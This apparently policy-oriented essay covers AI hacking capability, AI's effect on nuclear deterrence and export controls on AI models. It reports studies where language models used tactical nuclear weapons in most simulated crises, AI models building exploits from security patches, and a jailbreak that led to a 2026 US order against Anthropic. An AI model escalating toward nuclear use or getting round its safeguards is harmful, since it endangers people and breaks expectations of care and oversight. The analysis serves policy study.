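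Open models stay about the same distance behind the closed frontier, but that frontier keeps advancing, so anyone who downloads the newest open model gets a more capable hacking tool than the last. Martin quotes the NCSC's forecast that today's closed frontier "is likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". That frontier includes the two models that solved Zero Energy.

### Why the estimates differ

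Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the lag. AISI measures the time between the two models' releases. Epoch AI got its figure of six to seven months by counting back from October, when it made the comparison, although Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, had announced the model in August. Measuring between releases would shorten Epoch AI's figure to roughly four or five months, which is within AISI's range.

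A model often does better when a higher token limit lets it keep trying. The research group Lyptus measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. When it raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model went from handling 3.1-hour tasks to handling 10.5-hour tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's network tests allow far more tokens, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still improving at the limit. A state with plenty of computers could run a model for much longer than any of these tests did.

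The choice of benchmark can even reverse how models rank. Z.ai said that the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws into attacks. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on ExploitBench alone, and Epoch AI warns that some of its own scores come from only a few tests.

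Safeguards also make it harder to say who is ahead in practice. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. A government might get such a version if the developer cooperated, but a criminal or small state that pays for ordinary hosted access gets one with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an open model may already be the better hacking tool for these users, even if it comes second in the tests.

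### Who gains from a lag of months

Some defenders have already used the lag to repair their software. Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws found this way. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Once a user installs the update, an attacker with next year's open model will not find those flaws on that computer.

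Even a long lag before attackers get a frontier capability can be of little use if defenders update slowly. Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw, the maker releases a fix the same day, and attackers get a model able to find the flaw five months later. If half of the remaining unpatched computers install the fix every week, fewer than one in a million will still be exposed by then. If only half install it every year, about 75 per cent will be. Doubling the lag to ten months would cut that only to about 56 per cent. A slow organisation would gain more from updating faster than from any realistic extension of the lag.

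This calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but they can also identify it by comparing a program's code before and after a fix, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

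Open-weight models can also turn security fixes into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in its public code before the update reaches users. In a controlled test reported in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The browser has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

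A lead of several months gives defenders little protection here, because attackers can use a model they already have. The danger depends mainly on the time between publishing a repair and installing it. When defenders use AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws, the published repairs also give attackers hundreds of clues, so slow updating becomes more dangerous. A company could reduce the risk by keeping repairs private until the update is ready, but outsiders would then be less able to check its code.

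AI seems to help defenders whose software updates automatically and to hurt those who cannot update quickly. Armed forces can install a fix on their office computers overnight, but technicians may have to test a change to a weapon or command network for months before using it. Nuclear command systems have the same problem.

### Whether attackers are using the new abilities

Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, doubts that attackers need AI to discover new flaws. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws, because many organisations had not repaired ones that were years old. *Sovereign by necessity?* likewise reports that the AI campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. It also cites the NCSC's judgement that AI attacks tend to be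 "noisy" and fairly easy to detect.

Both arguments have become weaker. The Russian-linked group used AI specifically to avoid detection, and Zero Energy shows that the best models can get through stronger controls, at least in a simulation. In October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that some people called the month "Black October", though the disclosures alone do not show that attacks also surged. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes strained emergency teams but thinks this may be a sign that the system is working and more people are repairing flaws.

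Others think it is too late for containment. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026) read the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking models from malicious users, and argued that open models had closed the gap. The measurements support the first claim better than the second. Capable models are spreading, but a delay of four to seven months still gives a company like Mozilla time to act.

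There is less evidence about war than about spying and crime. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed mostly stole information. Cutting off a city's electricity at the moment an army attacks is harder, because the intruders have to understand the particular equipment and often have to stay hidden in the network for months. AI can save an established cyber unit a lot of labour on such work, but no public case shows how much it would add to the military result.

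Defenders also need to keep their access to the stronger models, and they lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the US order of June 2026. Open models have also helped defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

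## Whether AI makes nuclear forces stronger or more vulnerable

Armed forces are slow to patch the networks that control their nuclear weapons, so better hacking tools could make those networks less safe. But nuclear-armed states could also use AI to detect an attack sooner and keep their weapons hidden.

### What AI could do for a nuclear power

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, and command posts in bunkers and aircraft. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described it in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, alongside Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

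AI could compare signals from all these sensors and make early warning more accurate, one of the arguments for automation that Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) review in *Out of the Loop Again*. But real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Take a system that never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is:

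0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train AI on, so they have to use missile tests and simulations. The Soviet Union once used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz connect the program with a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

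After an attack, software could match the surviving weapons to targets, much as Maven matches aircraft to targets in a conventional war. It could also route orders around failed communication links. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

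AI could also protect the weapons. The essay describes using underwater drones to imitate a missile submarine and inserting fake images into an opponent's satellite data. If a decoy fails, only the decoy is lost, so deception is a safer use of AI than early warning, where a false alarm could start a war.

### The argument that hiding has become harder

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining states' ability to protect their arsenals. States have relied on hardening (putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealment, and redundancy (having more weapons than an attacker could destroy).

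Hardening has lost much of its value because missiles have become more accurate. The Belfer Center summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985 for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, but needs only two now.

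Most of that gain came from better guidance rather than AI. AI matters more for finding concealed forces, because satellites, drones and other sensors collect more data than analysts can examine. Lieber and Press point out that the United States struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 and now has far better sensors and faster data processing. Redundancy has also declined because the largest arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts.

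Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, finds the trend convincing but some of the evidence weak. Current submarine-hunting abilities are secret, so Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data. They also calculated how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledged in a footnote that the result does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

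If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* launchers survives is *pⁿ*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 12% | 2 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.9 | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 13% | 2 |

The same improvement in search endangers a small arsenal much more than a large one. When *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, an attack on 20 launchers that would probably have failed will probably succeed, while an attack on 200 launchers will still usually fail. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker must miss no more than about one in 190 on average if there are 20 launchers, and one in 1,900 if there are 200.

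Small nuclear powers also tend to have less money for new submarines, decoys and bunkers. Ludvik expects the great powers to keep survivable forces if they are willing to pay for them, but thinks smaller ones may be unable to compete. He adds that small arsenals have always been vulnerable, and that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one has ended in a disarming strike. Conventional forces, allies, norms and geography helped to prevent such strikes.

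The formula assumes that each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others', which is doubtful. The same weather, tactics and search software affect every launcher, so an attacker may find nearly all of them or miss many. For example, an attack on 200 launchers might work perfectly 98 times out of 100. In the other two cases, the defender fools the software and each launcher has an even chance of surviving. The average chance of destroying a launcher is still 0.99, but the chance that none survives is 98 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the launchers' chances were independent. When the attack fails, about 100 launchers survive.

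An attacker would therefore have to know both how often its software fails and how it fails. The attacker also cannot rehearse a strike on all of a rival's launchers, and launch crews who learn of the first explosions may move or fire before the rest of the attacker's weapons arrive. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

Even the 82 per cent chance of destroying every launcher in the table leaves almost one chance in five that at least one survives, and one missile could destroy a city. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes some strategists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. That argument is persuasive if a leader can leave a rival alone, but less so if the leader expects the rival to fire anyway, because a strike that destroys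 most of the rival's weapons may then look better than waiting.

### Finding missiles on the road

Large trucks carry mobile missiles between hiding places such as tunnels and bridges. AI is well suited to searching for these launchers. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of images to train a model on. The model can then reduce the area an attacker has to search.

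A mobile missile launcher rarely travels alone. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), it needs guards, and most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew. All these groups have to communicate, and an opponent can listen in and follow their vehicles with drones, satellites and hacked security cameras.

Even after finding a launcher, the attacker has to hit it before it moves too far. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the satellite saw it:

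π × 20² ≈ 1,260 square kilometres

A missile that arrives in ten minutes reduces the area a mobile launcher could have reached to about 140 square kilometres. The real area is smaller because launchers mostly keep to roads. Better image recognition does not shorten the missile's flight, so the attacker needs closer or faster weapons, or ones that it can redirect on the way. The defender can respond just by driving faster, since a 50 percent increase in speed makes the area 2.25 times larger.

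Continuous tracking would avoid some of this problem, but it is expensive. According to *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, tracking launchers by radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the defender has cheap ways to interfere. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other studies underestimate how well mobile missiles can survive because they assume that crews will operate the missiles badly. In an earlier study of China's DF-31 missile, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that an American radar system could follow the missiles continuously, but did not consider their survival guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

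Decoys make an attack harder still. Suppose a state mixes 20 real launchers with 80 fakes, and the attacker's software recognises 95 per cent of the real ones. On average, the target list will omit one real launcher. The attacker can avoid that risk by striking all 100 vehicles, but at two warheads each it would need 200 warheads, instead of 40 for the real launchers alone.

### Finding submarines

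A submarine is harder to find than a truck because seawater blocks radar and radio waves. Navies mainly listen for submarines, but sound bends as it passes through the ocean and mixes with the noise of ships and waves. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater.

The size of the ocean also makes false alarms a serious problem. If software searched 50 million square miles of ocean in one-mile squares and wrongly reported a submarine in only one square in a million, each full search would still produce 50 false contacts, probably more than the number of real missile submarines on patrol. The attacker would have to check every contact and then track the real submarines until it was ready to strike.

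Some scientists expect new sensors to overcome the difficulties of detecting submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warn in the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests combining satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake, with lasers that can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. Submarines could respond by operating deeper and more slowly, as some analysts cited in an article from City St George's, a London university, predict.

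Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only one of the technologies in this debate helps detect submarines, which is the use of AI to process sound from underwater microphones. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Winter-Levy cites a similar judgement by Stefanick (2025), who expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

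The sceptics' timetable depends heavily on research continuing at roughly its usual pace. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade brings a century's progress. The US Navy plans twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. At that pace, before the last one first deploys, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and sea trials take time however quickly AI produces ideas.

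Soviet missile submarines were vulnerable for part of the Cold War. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, so the United States could trail them. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is now building. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that public information about the project is limited and that any conclusions are tentative.

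### Disrupting command and stopping the survivors

An attacker that could stop the order to fire might not have to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but also the hardest to assess. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and may survive even a direct nuclear hit. A hacker might still corrupt incoming warnings or delay outgoing orders.

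A delay could give the attacker time to hit more launchers, but the attacker could not easily count on one. Nuclear networks are probably among the best protected a state has, with several separate channels for the same order. Intruders would usually need to stay inside for a long time to be ready at the right moment, and a defender who found them might conclude that an attack was coming. They also could not test their malware on the real network. AI might find flaws faster, but it would still have to work from a simulation built on incomplete intelligence.

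Killing or cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that can pass launch authority to lower levels of command if an attack cuts off the leaders.

Missile defence could stop some of the weapons that survive. Suppose the attacker destroys each of 200 single-warhead launchers with probability 0.99. Defences that stop 80 per cent of the warheads fired by the surviving launchers would then raise the chance that nothing gets through from 13 to 67 per cent. But missiles often release decoys along with their warheads, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors wasted on them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about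 $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse those economics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI does most of the design, testing and paperwork, and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper than attack. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, which would also make large satellite networks affordable.

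Pimpale's own figures suggest that AI would cut rocket costs by less than a factor of ten. Research and administration account for 49 to 69 per cent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require savings of roughly 70 to 80 per cent on building and launching the rockets. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, because much of their price covers engineering and testing.

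The lead would also have to last for the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors. Open-weight hacking models have recently trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months. If engineering models spread as quickly, a rival could start designing countermeasures long before the system was complete. The rival would still need the money and factories to build them, so a short lag in software would help a rich rival more than a poor one.

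### Conventional attacks on nuclear weapons

AI could help a state destroy another state's nuclear weapons with conventional ones. For example, a model could find a mobile launcher in satellite images, hackers could delay the warning that would tell its crew to move, and a conventional missile could then hit it. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found. Ludvik adds that conventional weapons are now accurate enough to destroy even some silos, and that in past crises, leaders who considered attacking another state's nuclear arsenal preferred to use conventional weapons.

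The attacker has to succeed at each step, so the overall chance of destroying a launcher is the product of three chances:

*p* = chance of finding it × chance that it is still there × chance that the weapon destroys it

The following numbers are invented to show how gains at each step combine against 20 launchers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensing: finds the launcher | 70% | 95% |
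| Cyber disruption and faster planning: launcher still there | 60% | 90% |
| Precision strike: weapon destroys it | 80% | 95% |
| **Overall chance for each launcher** | **34%** | **81%** |
| Average number of survivors out of 20 | 13 | 4 |
| Chance that none survives | Almost zero | 1.6% |

No single improvement would have left so few launchers intact. Even with all the improvements together, the attacker has less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 20 launchers. The defender may still be alarmed, because the four remaining missiles would have to get past the attacker's missile defences.

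Conventional counterforce also makes an attacker's intentions harder to read. A state at war has ordinary reasons to bomb radars, hack communications and hunt for missile trucks, some of which carry conventional weapons. The other side could see these attacks as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. An attacker may also be more willing to strike, since it does not have to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

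As with Maven, copied software is not enough on its own. A state also needs satellites, long-range weapons and trained people to threaten another country's nuclear arsenal, so the main threat still comes from a few rich states.

### Pressure to disperse, delegate or fire early

A state can react to an AI system it fears before anyone has built it. LawAI predicts that countries will take high-risk steps if they think advanced AI could take away their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how they could move towards hair-trigger alert, meaning readiness to launch at very short notice. A state has more reason to act on ambiguous signs of attack as its weapons become easier to destroy.

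Dispersal is usually the least dangerous response. Crews drive launchers out of their bases and submarines put to sea, so a single strike would destroy fewer of them. But the weapons are then outside their best-guarded sites, and an opponent watching by satellite may interpret the movement as preparation for an attack and could strike before it loses track of the launchers.

Delegation lets local commanders fire if they lose contact with the leadership. This makes an attack on the command network less useful, but it lets more people start a nuclear war, including someone who has only lost a radio link. An automatic launch system could also make retaliation more certain, but a hacker or a faulty sensor might trigger it when no attack had taken place. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the American analysts Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need such an "automated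 strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

Firing early carries the greatest risk. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, so it does not matter how many launchers the attack would have destroyed. Leaders have at most about 30 minutes to decide if the missiles come from another continent, and perhaps ten if they come from a nearby submarine. The decision depends on the warning system, and most of its alarms may be false.

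Uncertainty can also encourage restraint. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that a state unsure where its rival's weapons are may be less tempted to strike first, even if it spends more on spying and new arms. The rival, however, still does not know how many of its weapons that state has found.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Language models may summarise intelligence or suggest options in a crisis, even though most nuclear powers say people will keep control of any decision to launch. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash handle nuclear escalation. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power loosely modelled on the United States or the Soviet Union.

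Every pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without a numerical ranking. Random accidents sometimes made a chosen action more violent, and only the side whose action had changed knew about the accident.

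At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a full strategic strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lesser nuclear action. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won three-quarters of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have missed the danger. However, Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways,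 so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The rules probably account for some of the violence. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model could gain by escalating, without facing the destroyed cities and public anger that a real leader would. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

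A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. The highest rate of actual nuclear use was only 1.9 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

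A model in Payne's games faced an opponent that kept responding, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. The contrast between the two studies suggests that a model's advice depends heavily on the setting, which makes it hard to certify any model as safe for a crisis. Repeating the same question could also change the answer, and an adviser who asked only once would not know this. Across five runs that differed only in the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time on just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

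### Hiding or finding a nuclear programme

AI could also affect how many states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build or hide a nuclear programme and those that help others find it. General-purpose models might replace some of the scarce specialists a programme needs. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use AI to search satellite images, spot suspicious purchases in trade records, and tell earthquakes from nuclear tests.

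Allison and Herzog think the ability to detect a secret nuclear programme probably exceeds the ability to hide one today. Their index subtracts detection ability from hiding ability and starts at 20 − 50 = −30. The numbers are illustrative, and the index is for comparing scenarios rather than forecasting. They are concerned that companies improve general-purpose models every year for commercial reasons, while inspectors tend to get new powers and tools only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

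A state needs more than nuclear expertise to build a bomb, and one with weak institutions may struggle to use even the expertise it has. An AI model cannot supply enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are still the easiest part of a secret programme to find.

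## Whether export law can reach AI models

Export law has slowed secret nuclear programmes mainly by stopping shipments of the equipment they need. A model sent abroad over the internet does not pass through customs, so the law has to require the exporter to get a licence beforehand. Officials can require a licence only if the model or its end use meets a legal definition.

### The Wassenaar tests

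Most of these definitions come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on common lists and write them into their own laws. China is not a member and keeps its own lists. The Wassenaar lists cover equipment and extend to related software and "technology". Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains how each extension works.

Software needs a licence if an export control list describes it directly, or if its developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is the specific information needed for those purposes. It usually means blueprints, formulae and manuals, but Brockmann thinks it could include training data and trained models.

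The lists cover technology only if it is "required", meaning it enables a listed item to reach or exceed the performance that put it on the list. Suppose a list covers radars that can track a missile beyond a certain range. The antenna design that gives such a radar its extra range would count as "required", but knowledge of how radio waves behave would not, because every radar depends on it.

Software and technology "in the public domain" are generally exempt. The phrase means that anyone may have them and pass them on.

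A general model that writes code and answers questions would usually need no licence under these tests, because it was not specially designed for any listed item and is not responsible for any listed weapon's performance. A navy could use the model to plan patrols, but that would not make it specially designed for military use, just as it would not for a spreadsheet. The catch-all rules could still apply, for example if the buyer were an army under a United Nations arms embargo. Brockmann warns that controls on all widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

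It is harder to decide whether export law covers a labelled set of military images. Photographs of warships become evidence of what the set's maker wants a model to do once someone has drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers and labelled each one. The Wassenaar munitions list includes target-recognition equipment specially designed for military use, and a data set that lets such equipment recognise a destroyer could count as "required". Many arms producers collect and label their own images, which makes the purpose easier to prove. An exporter would have a better defence if the set covered every kind of ship and a port authority could use it too.

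Of the three items, a targeting model trained on those images fits the tests best. If engineers adapt it to guide a missile, it is software specially designed for a listed weapon. But it is also the easiest to send secretly, because a narrow vision model can cross an ordinary internet connection in less than a second.

The public-domain exemption can apply to all three, since it makes little sense to license a file that everyone can already download. Oddly, this means a developer may need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for the whole world.

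Brockmann suggests adding entries for particularly sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, with technical thresholds that exporters can check. Wassenaar decisions require consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on military AI seems unlikely soon. Even where an export needs a licence, officials have little guidance on whether to grant it. Treaties require them to refuse exports for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but no treaty specifies which conventional military uses of AI they should refuse.

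### Two earlier attempts to control software

Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Netscape therefore offered Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

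The controls delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, but they did not keep foreign programmers from getting it. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its source code (the instructions as programmers write them) in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

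The same constitutional question now arises for AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. A court might well distinguish weights from source code, since nobody can read a trillion numbers the way programmers read code.

The second precedent began in 2013, when Wassenaar members added an entry on "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences to take or change data or run outside commands. The entry covers the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

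Security researchers exchange technology for developing intrusion software every day to get flaws repaired. When the US Commerce Department proposed in 2015 to put the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on this technology into American law, they objected so strongly that it withdrew the proposal. Wassenaar members agreed on exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and Commerce issued its rule in 2021. The rule separated attackers from defenders reasonably well, but it took eight years to write. Open-weight hacking models now trail closed ones by well under a year, so an AI rule that took as long would describe models no longer in use.

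### The rule on weights

A fixed threshold avoids the argument over what a developer designed a model to do. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a new entry on the US control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore cross the line after about 33 trillion tokens:

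6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The threshold covered only the largest models, and any developer could calculate in advance whether it applied. Exports to close allies qualified for exceptions, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), while China and embargoed countries faced stricter limits. The rule did not cover open-weight models, because nobody can contain weights after publication. It also excluded small targeting models, which need far less compute.

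The rule gave companies 120 days to prepare. On 13 May 2025, as that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, so the entry was never tested in practice. The Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, whereas the law firm Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

### The order of June 2026

The next attempt was an order to a single company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person, even the company's own foreign employees in the United States, and led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide within hours.

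Commerce acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

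The government had grounds for concern about hosted access in general. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had used an ordinary Claude service to break into companies' networks, without having the model's weights. Mythos 5 was more capable than the model the group used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record supports a fear of foreign military intelligence using these models.

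The order was nevertheless a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the order blocked Americans only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, an attacker could switch to that model.

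Two weeks later Commerce narrowed the restriction. Its letter of 26 June let "certain trusted partners", US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model, but the letter did not ease the restriction for users of Fable 5. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

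Even a permanent order would have delayed foreigners' access to a comparable model by only about five months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, became available. That delay might be worth having if defenders used the time, but the order took Mythos 5 away from them too.

### The dispute over hosted access

A foreign customer typed a request, and a computer run by Anthropic or one of its partners calculated and returned an answer. Nobody outside Anthropic received a copy of either model. Whether providing those answers counts as an export depends on what the exporter is considered to have sent.

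Of the three possibilities Rozenshtein considers, model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to repair the safeguards.

The second possibility is that the model's answers are the export. If a customer asks for help with a cyberattack, the answer could contain information that someone needs to build a controlled hacking tool. The 2013 entry on intrusion software makes this more plausible, because it covers technology for developing such software. This theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but most of what a model writes is unrelated to anything on the list. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce named the models in its letter and did not mention individual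 answers. Commerce also did not say which listed items the models helped to make.

American law treats the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer who shows a secret chip design to a visiting Chinese colleague in California has exported it to China. To control access to an AI model this way, the Commerce Department would have to argue that letting someone use the model also counts as releasing it.

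The department's past positions make that difficult. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. When it revised the definition of release in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that a theoretical chance of access does not count as one.

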